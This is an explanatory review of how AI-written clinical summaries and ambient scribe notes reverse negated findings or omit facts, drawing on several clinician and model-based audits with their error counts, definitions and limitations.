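# Flipped negations and omitted facts in AI-written clinical and legal summaries

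## What counts as a flipped negation or an omission

Large language models now draft some clinical summaries, which condense a consultation or medical record into a shorter text. These drafts can read well and still contain flipped negations or omissions. A flipped negation is a statement that reverses the yes-or-no sense of the source because a "no" or "not" was dropped, added or moved. An omission is a fact in the source that matters for the summary's purpose but is missing from the summary. Summaries of court judgments can contain the same two errors.

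Take an invented visit. A 62-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis sees her family doctor about a dry cough that has lasted a week. She has no fever and has not coughed up blood. When the doctor goes through her medicines, she answers that she has not stopped her methotrexate, a weekly tablet that damps down the immune system. She adds that penicillin made her face swell when she was a girl, and that her bus was late. Her chest sounds clear. The doctor thinks a virus is the likely cause and tells her to come back in a week if she is no better. Software drafts this summary:

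> 62-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. Dry cough for one week, no fever, no blood in sputum. Has stopped methotrexate. Chest clear. Likely viral. To return in one week if no better.

A week later she returns with a fever and sees a different doctor, who has only the summary. Methotrexate occasionally inflames the lungs, often starting with a dry cough, so a doctor who knew she was taking it would consider stopping it. This doctor believes she is already off it, suspects a bacterial infection instead, and prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. A careful doctor would ask about allergies again, but nothing in the summary suggests a need to. The first mistake came from a missing "not" and the second from a missing sentence. The summary also leaves out the late bus, but nobody would call that omission an error.

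### Who writes clinical summaries and who reads them

The clinician who saw the patient normally writes the visit note. Doctors write a discharge summary at the end of a hospital stay, and its narrative part, the hospital course, describes what happened. Junior doctors write many of these summaries. *Quality of discharge summaries prepared by first year internal medicine residents* examined 90 summaries dictated by 24 new residents and found inaccurate medication items in about one in three. A chart summary condenses a patient's whole record for a clinician who has no time to read it.

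Different readers need different things from a summary. In *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2026) list the readers of a discharge summary from a neonatal intensive care unit: clinicians who need diagnoses and treatments, outpatient doctors who need a follow-up plan, parents who will care for the baby at home, and the billing office. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) call emergency department summaries a critical link between emergency and outpatient doctors, and cite research in which patients without a summary had a 79 percent higher rate of readmission within seven days.

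Both teams had language models write the summaries. The most visible product in this field is the ambient scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. McDill (2026), writing for the University of Minnesota's School of Public Health, counts scribes among the fastest-growing AI tools that clinicians use. The US Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, cautioned in its July 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* that the accuracy of AI tools for medical notes and coding may be difficult to verify.

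### Faithfulness and truth

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. Suppose the woman with the cough had misremembered and had actually run out of methotrexate a month before. "Has stopped methotrexate" would then be true but unfaithful, because she told the doctor the opposite. A reviewer can check faithfulness against the transcript, but checking truth may require a pharmacy record or a blood test.

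A summary can also be medically plausible but go beyond its source. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* covers phone calls about people with heart attacks. In one call, the caller mentioned cirrhosis and an altered mental state. The model's summary listed hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver disease, although the caller had never named that diagnosis. Raters did not report the inference as inaccurate, but they labeled it a hallucination, meaning content that the source does not support.

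The labeling guideline in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) separates faithfulness to the source from medical accuracy. Annotators compare a patient's after-visit summary with the hospital course and mark facts that the course does not support, facts that contradict it, and facts that are medically wrong. The guideline also allows ordinary medical advice that the hospital course does not contain, a sensible exception that makes the standard looser than strict faithfulness.

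What counts as an error also depends on the text the summary is compared with. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues, 2025) defined both omission and hallucination against the discharge instructions a physician had written for the same patient. Those instructions are a reference summary rather than the source, and reference summaries contain errors too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written reference notes with the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, so a model that copied the transcript perfectly would lose marks when scored against one of these notes.

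To be faithful, a statement must agree with the source as a whole, not just with one sentence in it. Williams and colleagues describe a summary that gave the final plan as following up laboratory results and psychiatric recommendations. The emergency note did contain that plan, but only as an interim one at a change of shift. The actual final plan was that the patient was safe for discharge.

### Reversed, missing or hardened into fact

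Clinicians record many findings as absent because the absence bears on the diagnosis. These findings are called pertinent negatives, such as "no fever" and "no blood in sputum" in the invented visit. Three things can happen to a pertinent negative, or to a statement near it, and people often confuse them.

A summary can turn a negative finding into a positive one. In one case from Williams and colleagues, the emergency note recorded a negative HINTS exam, a bedside check of eye movements in dizzy patients, but GPT-4's summary reported it as positive. A summary can also turn a positive finding into a negative one, which gives false reassurance. In another summary, the model reported a scan as normal, and a reviewer commented that the "CT pelvis was not negative". *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, found a note that said the patient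 denied swelling and redness, although the patient had reported inflamed knees and the examination had found both.

A summary can instead leave the negative out. If "no blood in sputum" had vanished from the invented summary, the next doctor would not believe anything false. The doctor would merely be unable to tell whether anyone had asked. That costs a repeated question at best, and at worst an unnecessary test or a wrong guess. (The opposite also happens. Fox and colleagues found negative histories in notes of consultations where nobody had raised the symptom, and classed them as fabrications. Such a statement has no source statement to reverse, so it is not a flipped negation.)

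Presenting something uncertain or only planned as fact is a separate error from flipping a negation, because it can happen without changing a "no" or "not". In the scribe audit, the note recorded an electrocardiogram that the clinician still had to arrange as done, and a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. In the heart-attack calls, medication that the referring doctor had considered or had ready was several times recorded as given. Clinicians also make this error. One of the human-written reference notes turned "i think you've got a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) scores certainty separately from factual faithfulness, which seems right, because a summary can name the correct finding but omit the word "suspicious" before it. Scoring is difficult, though,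 and two radiologists' agreement on certainty was only 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about the same as their 0.54 on factual faithfulness.

### Why so much of a record is negative, and why much of it must go

Doctors diagnose largely by ruling out causes. A cough has dozens of possible causes, and each absent sign makes some of them less likely, so a doctor who records only the signs that are present leaves out much of the reasoning. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* analyzed 6,000 radiology reports and found that about 15 percent of all words belonged to negative or speculative statements unrelated to any abnormal finding.

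A few short, common words account for most negations in clinical text, so the meaning of many clinical statements depends on a single word. About 95 percent of the negative statements in sentence form in those reports opened with "no", "without", "not" or "none". *Negated bio-events*, a paper on negation in biomedical text, cites a count by Mutalik and colleagues in 40 medical documents, in which "no" made up 49 percent of the negations, "denies" or "denied" 21 percent, "not" 13 percent and "without" 10 percent.

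A summary cannot keep every fact in its source. The emergency notes that Williams and colleagues used were about 800 words long, and GPT-4's summaries were about 235. Raters of the heart-attack calls often praised the model for filtering out talk that the receiving team did not need. Whether an omission is an error depends on the fact's salience, or how much it deserves a place in the summary, and salience depends on who will read the summary and for what purpose. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* that the best omission rate varies with the context, the quality of the input and the person who receives the summary.

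Whether a missing detail counts as an omission can be a close call, as an example from Alqahtani and colleagues shows. A physician's discharge instructions told the patient to stop atenolol because metoprolol was replacing it. One model's version included metoprolol but left out the instruction to stop atenolol. A pharmacist would probably infer the replacement because both drugs are beta-blockers, but a patient at home might take both.

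Researchers differ in how they decide which facts are important enough to count as omissions when left out, and their omission counts depend on the method. Williams and colleagues left the decision to the reviewing doctors. Singh and colleagues listed in advance 72 fields that a neonatal summary should cover. *CARE* (2026) explicitly defines an omission as a source sentence that is both important and not covered by the summary. Clinicians agreed fairly well on which sentences met both criteria, with F1 scores of 0.85 for hospital courses and 0.72 for clinic conversations, where 1 is full agreement.

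Without written rules, agreement between graders can be very low. In Fox and colleagues' benchmark, two language models that graded the importance of the same details reached a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, but a different pair of models graded a larger set of details, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference.

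### How researchers sort the errors

Most schemes agree on what to call a missing fact. They disagree about a reversed one.

| Study | A reversed finding | A missing fact | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Hallucination, of the "negation" type | Omission, if clinically relevant | Major or minor |
| Williams and colleagues | Inaccuracy | Omission, if the reviewer thinks it relevant | Potential harm from 0 to 7 |
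| Singh and colleagues | Contradiction | Omission, if one of the 72 fields calls for it | 0, 0.5 or 1 for each field and quality |
| Fox and colleagues (scribe audit) | Wrong output, of the "negation" type | Omission | Critical, supporting or peripheral |

The disagreement affects comparisons of hallucination rates. Williams and colleagues call a statement a hallucination only if its correct value is nowhere in the source. A reversed finding always has its correct value in the source, so a hallucination rate from their study leaves out reversals. Asgari and colleagues include reversals, which made up 30 percent of the hallucinations they counted.

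Studies use the label "negation" differently. Asgari and colleagues define it as output that negates a clinically relevant fact. Read literally, that covers "fracture" turning into "no fracture", while the reverse might be classed as fabrication. The scribe audit also counts warnings that lost their urgency as negations. In one case, a clinician had told a patient to make urgent contact after sudden weight gain, and the note attached this instruction to a routine booking, without adding or removing a "not". Clinicians without a classification scheme use terms even more loosely. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters noted 11 cases of wrong or invented content in AI-written chart summaries and used the word "hallucination" for one of them.

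An error's severity is separate from its type. Asgari and colleagues define a major error as one that could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, and any other error as minor. Both errors in the invented summary are major. Williams and colleagues had an emergency physician rate each error on a scale from no potential for harm to potential for death. All of these grades are a reader's predictions based on a text, so they don't show what happened to any patient.

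An error's severity can also differ from its rated importance. The scribe audit lists 44 findings, covering about 20 distinct errors, in which a note turned a relative time, such as "yesterday", into an exact calendar date. The AI reviewers who rated importance put two of the 44 findings in their top class, but 12 were critical under a written clinical rubric.

### One changed word, and no text at all

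In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization*, annotators of after-visit summaries mark the smallest stretch of text that needs replacing to make the statement correct. For a flipped negation, this is a word or two. "Has stopped methotrexate" differs from the faithful version by three letters. The drug, grammar and topic are all right, so a reader who checks only that the consultation mentioned methotrexate will miss the error. To find it, the reader has to compare what the summary says about the drug with what was said in the consultation.

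An omission "leaves no text to point at", as Fox and colleagues put it in their study of model judges, so the search for one has to start from the source. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) therefore describes two separate checks. The first takes a statement from the summary, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", and fails it if the matching record entry is "treated for pneumonia". The second looks for important statements in the record that have no close counterpart in the summary.

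A fact can be missing from one part of a clinical note but present in another, which makes omissions harder to find. Fox and colleagues found that 32 percent of the facts they traced appeared in more than one place in a note. For example, an examination finding can be missing from the examination section while the diagnosis further down still refers to it. Whether that counts as an omission depends on which part the next clinician reads.

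Checking for omissions also takes more work than checking for unsupported statements. Asgari and colleagues had doctors check 12,999 note sentences for support in the transcripts, and nearly four times as many transcript sentences (49,590) for facts missing from the notes. When a note lacked something in the transcript, the doctors had to decide whether it was relevant.

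## Clinician audits of summaries made for research

The most direct way to find these errors is to give a doctor the summary, its source and enough time to compare them. Several research teams have done this with summaries that a model wrote only for the study, so the doctors could check them without a patient waiting. Asgari and colleagues ran what they believe is the largest such check of AI-written notes, and most of the evidence these audits provide on flipped negations comes from their counts.

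### 450 notes, sentence by sentence

Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They tried 18 configurations that varied the prompt, the output format or the number of steps, with 25 notes for each. Fifty doctors, who had first passed a short test on the labeling, checked the notes for £5 apiece. Two of them compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience settled their disagreements. The checking software highlighted the closest matching sentences in the other document. This probably helps reviewers catch a flipped negation, because the closest match to "has stopped methotrexate" is the sentence it reverses. It helps less with an omission, because the missing fact has no true match in the note.

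The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 note sentences, or 1.47 percent. They classed 82 as fabrications, 56 as negations, 33 as mixing up separate topics and 20 as inventing a cause. They also marked 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45 percent, as omitted from the notes. They graded 44 percent of the hallucinations and 16.7 percent of the omissions as major. The researchers conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. They are most concerned about negations, because a reader who was not at the consultation may be unable to tell which version is true.

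All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a scribe company. Their starting prompts came from the company's product, and the company's senior clinicians made the final decisions on the labels. An outside adjudicator would have been better, but the authors published the configurations that failed badly, which counts in their favor.

### What the doctors called a negation

Asgari and colleagues define a negation as output that negates a clinically relevant fact, and they give two examples. In one, which the reviewer graded as major, a patient had reported tiredness and feeling hot, but the note read "No other significant symptoms." In the other, graded as minor, the note stated that a patient had not had any surgeries or hospitalizations, although she had once needed care for a peanut allergy.

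In both cases, GPT-4 wrote a sweeping negative that covered more than the patient had denied and left out a positive fact, rather than dropping a "not" from a sentence it was copying. These errors are part omission and part false statement. The paper's longer description of the category, clinical events that someone mentioned but the note did not record, would also fit a plain omission. However, the paper classed a similar error as fabrication, in which a note ruled out stiffness in the joints when the consultation had covered only the neck. The 56 negations therefore overlap with flipped negations in the strict sense, but the published examples don't show how many of the 56 are strict flips.

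Some notes omitted pertinent negatives. One left out a patient's statement, "No allergies at all", and the reviewer graded the omission as major. Other major omissions included a racing heart, which would have pointed toward a clot in the lung or an infection, and a two-pack-a-day smoking habit in a patient with chest pain. Another note left out the instruction to call straight back if a pregnancy test was positive. Of the major omissions, 55 percent concerned the current complaint and 35 percent concerned background such as past illnesses, medicines and allergies.

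### Per sentence or per note

The percentages that Asgari and colleagues report are shares of sentences. Dividing the same counts by the 450 notes gives a different impression.

| Error | Count | Share of sentences checked | Average per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 56 | 0.43% of note sentences | 0.12 |
| Any hallucination | 191 | 1.47% of note sentences | 0.42 |
| Major hallucination | 84 | 0.65% of note sentences | 0.19 |
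| Any omission | 1,712 | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 3.8 |
| Major omission | 286 | 0.58% of transcript sentences | 0.64 |

One negation error in 232 sentences works out to one for every eight notes. A doctor who sees 25 patients a day would therefore get about three negation errors a day, along with about 16 major omissions.

The choice of denominator changes which major error looks more common. Major hallucinations are slightly more common than major omissions when counted per sentence, but each note has on average more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. This happens because omissions are divided by the sentences in the transcript, which average 110, while hallucinations are divided by the sentences in the note, which average only 29. Many transcript sentences are greetings, questions and repetitions that no note should contain, so including them makes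 the omission rate look small. A better denominator would be the number of facts that belonged in the note. Nobody counted those, but if every note sentence and every omitted sentence held one such fact, the notes missed about 12 percent of them. The paper's conclusion that a single hallucination is more likely to be serious than a single omission is correct, but a patient's note is still more likely to have a serious omission than a serious hallucination.

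All of these figures are averages that include configurations nobody would put into use. One configuration that the authors abandoned accounts for 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Two of the 18 account for 108 of the 286 major omissions, while the best had none. The averages also include a set of notes that clinicians wrote for comparison, which had slightly more major hallucinations and fewer omissions than one of the better GPT-4 configurations. The 0.12 is therefore not the error rate of any particular product.

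Asgari and colleagues also argue that their best configurations beat human note-takers. They cite a human figure from Moramarco and colleagues of one error and four omissions per note, not split into major and minor, but compare it with a count of major errors only. With minor omissions included, the average across all configurations is 3.8 omissions per note, about the same as the human figure. The configuration with no major omissions has 2.2 per note, which is still fewer than the human four, though different reviewers counted the human and AI omissions.

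### One hundred emergency visits

Williams and colleagues drew 100 real visits at random from about 202,000 at the University of California, San Francisco, and had GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 summarize the emergency clinician's note from each. Two emergency medicine residents reviewed each summary. Of GPT-4's summaries, 47 percent omitted something relevant, 42 percent contained a hallucination and 10 percent contained an inaccuracy, the category that includes reversed findings. A third had no errors. GPT-3.5 did worse on every measure, with inaccuracies in 36 percent of its summaries and no errors in only 10 percent.

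The reviewers' comments describe ten inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries. Two are clear reversals of findings, from the eye-movement test and the pelvic scan described earlier. In a third, arguable case, GPT-4 called a patient who had never smoked a "former smoker" (the patient was a former drinker). That is two or three reversals per 100 summaries, compared with about 12 negation errors per 100 notes in the Tortus audit, which used the same June 2023 release of GPT-4. Part of the gap must come from the Tortus audit's broader definition of negation. Part may come from the source material, because an emergency note already contains statements such as "HINTS negative" that a model only has to copy, whereas in a consultation the model has to work out the finding from what two people said.

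Omissions were most common in the physical examination, where 20 percent of GPT-4's summaries lacked something relevant, and in the history of the presenting complaint (10 percent). Inaccuracies and hallucinations were most common in the plan. The reviewers' comments add up to 64 omissions, or 0.64 per summary, about a sixth of the rate that Asgari's doctors found. Some of the difference is probably because the residents reviewed each summary section by section and did not have to account for each source sentence. Their checklist also asked about "positive examination findings", which probably led them to undercount lost pertinent negatives, although they did note five missing negative findings, such as the absence of fever.

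The potential harm of GPT-4's errors averaged 0.57 on the 0-to-7 scale, with inaccuracies at 0.70, omissions at 0.67 and hallucinations at 0.42. Three errors scored 4 or more, meaning at least a potential for permanent harm. Two of them were omissions: one summary left out that staff had called a stroke alert, and another left out an eye pressure measurement. The third and worst, at 6, occurred partly because the hospital had blanked out identifying details in the notes for research. GPT-4 filled one blank with a diagnosis of vertigo, likely due to a stroke, for a patient who had a migraine. Fifteen hallucinations filled such blanks, which would not exist in normal use. Without those and the unrequested but often sensible follow-up advice, the share of error-free summaries rises from 33 to 47 percent.

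Other audits also found more omissions than inaccuracies. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, raters of the heart-attack calls mentioned missing laboratory tests, history and examination findings more often than wrong statements. Low harm scores also recur. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, the model's narratives contained more errors than the physicians', but few that raters considered dangerous.

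### An audit that found no omissions

*Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues, 2026) reports no omissions. The researchers translated 63 outpatient notes by 19 German psychiatrists into English and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them in plain, empathetic language for patients. Three psychiatrists then compared the versions and counted 134 errors in a random 20 of the rewritten notes, or 6.7 per note. In 55 of these errors, the model had added speculation.

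The paper attributes the absence of omissions partly to its prompt, which it says stressed keeping the whole content. The printed prompt restricted the model to what the note explicitly states but did not require it to include everything, and GPT-3.5 broke that restriction in 19 of the 20 notes. The task seems a better explanation. The original notes averaged 88 words and the rewritten ones 122. Omissions in summaries come largely from choosing what to leave out, and a model that can make a short text longer does not have to make that choice.

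The error categories may also hide some omissions. One psychiatrist had written "No suicidality", which rules out suicidal thoughts, intentions and behavior. GPT-3.5 changed this to say that the patient does not express suicidal thoughts, which keeps the negation but drops intentions and behavior. The paper classifies this as a misinterpreted psychiatric term, although it is equally an omission.

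The researchers' examples also include a flipped negation that they classed as a misinterpreted symptom, so anyone searching their results for negation errors would find none. A psychiatrist noted that a patient sleeps, or feels that she does, without looking at the clock. In the rewritten version she sleeps "but feels like she doesn't". The three psychiatrists' agreement was modest (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0.67 is a common minimum), so a different team might well have sorted these cases differently.

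### Audits from 2026

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are old models by now. Two audits from mid-2026 cover other systems, but neither gives a usable rate of flipped negations.

Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, applied Asgari's categories to 11 summaries from a commercial service at a hospital in Kyoto. They found 19 hallucinations, ten of them major, and no negations. Most of the hallucinations were outdated information presented as current, such as an early assessment score. The vendor does not disclose which model it uses. Eleven summaries are too few to conclude much from the absence of negations. If negation errors were as common as in the Tortus audit, a sample this size would contain none about one time in four.

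The same audit found one omission, a surprisingly low number. The two reviewers compared each statement in the summary with the record, which is a poor way to notice missing facts. They had planned to assess separately how comprehensive the summaries were, but ran out of time.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on 256 cases of acute poisoning at a Chinese hospital. Each model used the earlier notes to write the senior physician's first ward-round record, which includes diagnosis and prognosis as well as summary. Three emergency physicians reviewed the models' records and the physicians' own without knowing who or what had written each one. GPT-5.1 averaged 1.45 omissions per record and DeepSeek 1.62, compared with 0.68 for physicians. Typical omissions were changes in vital signs and positive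 findings from abdominal examinations. All three groups had roughly one fabrication for every four records. Despite the omissions, the reviewers gave DeepSeek's records the highest overall quality score of the three groups.

Newer models therefore still omit facts, at least on this task. Zhu and colleagues have no category for flipped negations, so these remain uncounted. They class an examination finding that contradicts the source as a fabrication, along with content that has no basis in the source.

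The paper's harm results appear to contain statistical mistakes. The paper reports no significant difference in average harm (P = 0.38) but a significant difference in the number of high-harm records, with eight for DeepSeek, five for GPT-5.1 and two for physicians (P = 0.02). Recalculating from the printed figures reverses both results. The averages and standard deviations give a test statistic of about 12.6, not the reported 0.97, so the difference in average harm is highly significant. The high-harm counts give a P of about 0.16, which is not significant. If the printed figures are right, the models' errors carried somewhat more potential harm on average, and the difference in high-harm records could be due to chance.

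### Negation in translation

Work on translation suggests that models handle "not" very well. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, had six small open models translate sentences between English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. One test set had 216 sentences, each in an affirmative and a negated version. The models preserved whether a sentence was affirmative or negated in at least 97 percent of translations from English and at least 93 percent of translations into English. The failures include sentences that a model left untranslated or ambiguous, so outright reversals were rarer than the failure rates.

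These are small models by current standards, so the flips in clinical notes are unlikely to come from a basic inability to handle "not". But a model with near-perfect accuracy per sentence can still make frequent errors per note. Suppose a note contains ten negative statements. A model that gets each one right 98.8 percent of the time will average 0.12 negation errors per note, the same figure as in the Tortus audit. At 97 percent, about one note in four would contain at least one error.

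Translation also lacks most of the steps at which a summary can go wrong. In the test sentences, "not" is next to the verb it negates. In a consultation, the doctor asks "Any allergies?" and the patient answers "Nothing", so the model has to combine the question and the answer to get one negative fact. In a long record, it may have to merge a dozen statements, some of which later entries supersede. A translator also has no reason to write a catch-all such as "No other significant symptoms."

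The form of negation differs too. Nguyen and colleagues concentrated on explicitly negated verbs, as in "is not happy", and left words such as "fail" and "lack" to future work. Mutalik and colleagues' count showed that clinicians write "no" and "denies" more often than "not".

In one of their side experiments, which may be relevant here, they disturbed the models' internal activity at random. The models sometimes dropped a negation (in up to 8 percent of sentences, for the worst combination of model and language) but almost never added one. Both negation errors that Asgari's team published are added negatives. Two examples are weak evidence, but they fit overgeneralization better than a "not" lost through noise.

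A summary can also keep a negation but change the meaning, and a check for flipped negations would not catch the error. One of the German psychiatrists recorded that a patient's urge to punish herself had gone and that she was no longer taking paracetamol, which she had used to harm herself. GPT-3.5 correctly wrote that she was no longer taking it, but according to Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues, its version reads as if she had stopped a prescribed medicine against advice.

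### Small samples and disputed relevance

Reviewers in these studies had the source documents and more time than a doctor has between patients, so their error counts are probably the best available for the summaries they read.

Estimating how common a rare error is takes far more texts. Two clear reversals in 100 emergency summaries are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2 to 7 percent. Most of the 450 notes in the Tortus audit cover the same 25 consultations, so they provide less evidence than notes from 450 separate consultations would. One confusing exchange could cause errors in many configurations and be counted each time. Both main audits also used a GPT-4 release that was more than three years old by December 2026, and GPT-5.1 was a year old by then.

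Rare errors are also hard to label consistently. In *CARE*, each clinician marked between 2 and 32 hallucinated sentences per dataset, and the F1 score for agreement between two clinicians ranged from 0.44 to 0.80. Williams and colleagues report much higher agreement, from 91.9 percent for omissions to 95.8 percent for inaccuracies, but these percentages are not corrected for chance. Most sections of most summaries contained no error, so two reviewers would usually agree simply because neither found one.

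Reviewers have more trouble agreeing on omissions, because they also have to judge relevance. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system that searches a patient's record for facts missing from a summary. Two clinicians independently judged its top ten candidates for each of 25 AI-written hospital course summaries. Of the 250 candidates, 141 were meaningful omissions according to at least one clinician, but only 71 according to both. They agreed on 72 percent of the candidates, compared with about half expected by chance.

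In 24 of the 25 hospital courses, the summary lacked something that both clinicians thought meaningful. Summaries in *OmitEHR* average 5.6 omissions each if one clinician's vote is enough and 2.8 if both must agree. Williams's residents, who had no list of candidate omissions to work from, found a relevant omission in 47 of 100 summaries. The two rates are not directly comparable, because hospital stays are longer and more complicated than emergency visits, but the gap raises the possibility that reviewers without a list miss many omissions.

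## Audits of scribes and chart summarizers in use

The vendor of an AI scribe chooses its speech recognition, language model, prompt and note layout, so error rates for GPT-4 with a researcher's prompt may not apply to it. Several teams have therefore audited the finished products. Most used simulated visits, because these give every product the same consultation and reviewers a reliable transcript. The main audit of a scribe with real patients relied on the doctors' memory of the visit.

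### Omissions in simulated visits

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's part and a medical resident read the doctor's. One of two commercial scribes drafted a note from each reading, and the resident then checked the draft for errors. The residents found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 drafts. Both products made about three errors per note, but omissions made up 83 percent of one product's errors and 54 percent of the other's.

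Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated visits to four commercial scribes and a free one. They compared each note with a checklist of facts that two clinical experts drew up for the visit. On average, the notes omitted or distorted 26.3 percent of these facts, and omissions made up 76.3 percent of the errors. The checklist shows how many facts belonged in each note, a denominator the Tortus audit lacked. The four commercial scribes left out 13 to 19 percent of the facts, and the free one left out 34 percent. The rough 12 percent figure for the GPT-4 notes in the Tortus audit is close to the low end of the commercial scribes' range.

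The highest published share of omissions, 86.3 percent, comes from *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024), which tested ChatGPT-4 rather than a scribe. Kernberg, Gold and Mohan pasted professional transcripts into ChatGPT-4 with a one-line prompt, three times for each visit. Gold and Mohan also worked on the five-scribe audit, which reused the same 14 visits and their checklists, so the two studies are not independent evidence that omissions are the most common type of error.

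Together, these studies show that most errors arose when the model turned the transcript into a note, not from mishearing. ChatGPT-4 averaged 23.6 errors per note even with clean transcripts, compared with 16.4 for the five scribes. The commercial scribes' own transcripts averaged 13.9 errors, but only about a fifth of those reached the note, accounting for about three of the roughly 13 errors in an average note from these products.

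Checklists also inflate the share of omissions, because a missing fact leaves an item unticked, while an invented symptom matches no item and is easier to overlook. However, omissions were also the most common error when Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, compared the output of seven scribes with transcripts of eight recorded consultations. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) tested six products on four simulated visits and again found omissions common, though they rated every product's notes good to excellent.

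Anderson and a colleague judged that 13 errors could cause severe harm or death, and nine of them involved omissions. Two products left out an aspirin allergy that a pregnant patient had reported. In a visit for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, one product left out the doctor's observation that the patient was lethargic, and another described the patient as alert. The false "alert" is probably more dangerous than the omission, because a reader who finds nothing about the patient's mental state may still ask about it.

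They rated only one error as potentially fatal. A doctor treating pneumonia with sepsis had ordered immediate admission and an intravenous antibiotic. According to the free scribe's note, the doctor would consider admission and start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection. ChatGPT-4 had made a similar mistake in the earlier study, where its note on a pneumonia case put off the decision to admit. Both errors turn a firm decision into a possibility, the opposite of the hardening described earlier, and neither involves a "not".

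### One note in three

The largest of these audits is the August 2026 census by Fox and colleagues. All four authors work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI. They have no stake in any scribe, but Composo benefits when audits find errors. They did not use Composo's products in the audit, and they published their prompts and all their findings, but not the scribes' notes or names.

The census involved no real patients. Three commercial scribes wrote 565 notes on 142 consultations: 57 between British clinicians and actors, 45 simulated American visits, and 40 that Fox and colleagues wrote. One product wrote two versions of each note. Claude Opus 5 then checked every note 12 times, looking for a different kind of error in each of the first 11 passes and for any other errors in the last. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5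 each tried to refute each of these, with a third model to break ties, and 618 remained. Because several passes could catch the same mistake, Fox and colleagues estimate that these represent about 265 distinct errors.

At least one finding survived in 31.3 percent of the notes. Some of the errors, namely invented names, sexes and dates, might not occur in a clinic where the scribe is connected to the patient's record. One note, for example, called a patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug, because the real name was inaudible. Without these errors, the figure falls to 24.8 percent. The authors' own scenarios did not inflate the rate, which was highest, at 43.4 percent, in notes on the actors' consultations.

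Two of the three products documented physical examinations in telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note had a physical examination section that described the rash. Fox and colleagues found such examinations in ten consultations, but they could not calculate a rate because they did not know how many of the 142 took place by telephone. The patient's description of the rash may be accurate, but a later reader will assume that a clinician saw it.

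The largest group of findings, 111 from 33 consultations, concerns allergies and medicines. In one case, the patient answered the clinician's question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription and nothing about allergies. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the allergy question, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. This error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. One product also left out diagnoses that the clinician had stated. After a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, the product's note included the advice but not the diagnosis.

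Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which possible errors the AI models had upheld. A physician author agreed with 20 of 21 findings, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. They also accepted all 13 possible errors that the models had rejected and the team had mixed in. Either the models rejected many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error. The census doesn't show which explanation is right.

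### How often products reverse a fact

One of the census's 12 passes was specifically for finding denials recorded as reports, or the reverse. It produced 167 candidates, of which 24 were kept. That is about 4 per 100 notes, before accounting for duplicates, compared with 12 negation errors per 100 notes in the Tortus audit.

The figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues had Opus 5 review a sample of the candidates again, keeping any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. It kept between 63 and 94 percent of the candidates in every category large enough to measure. If that holds for all 167 negation candidates, the census would contain 19 to 28 reversals per 100 notes. Some would be too trivial for a doctor to care about, but the strict count of 4 probably underestimates the total number of reversals.

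Sixteen of the surviving reversals, from only four consultations, are false denials of swelling or redness. More than one product made reversals, but no two made them on the same consultation. This suggests that reversals don't come only from a few confusing exchanges that would mislead any scribe, although with so few cases the pattern could be chance.

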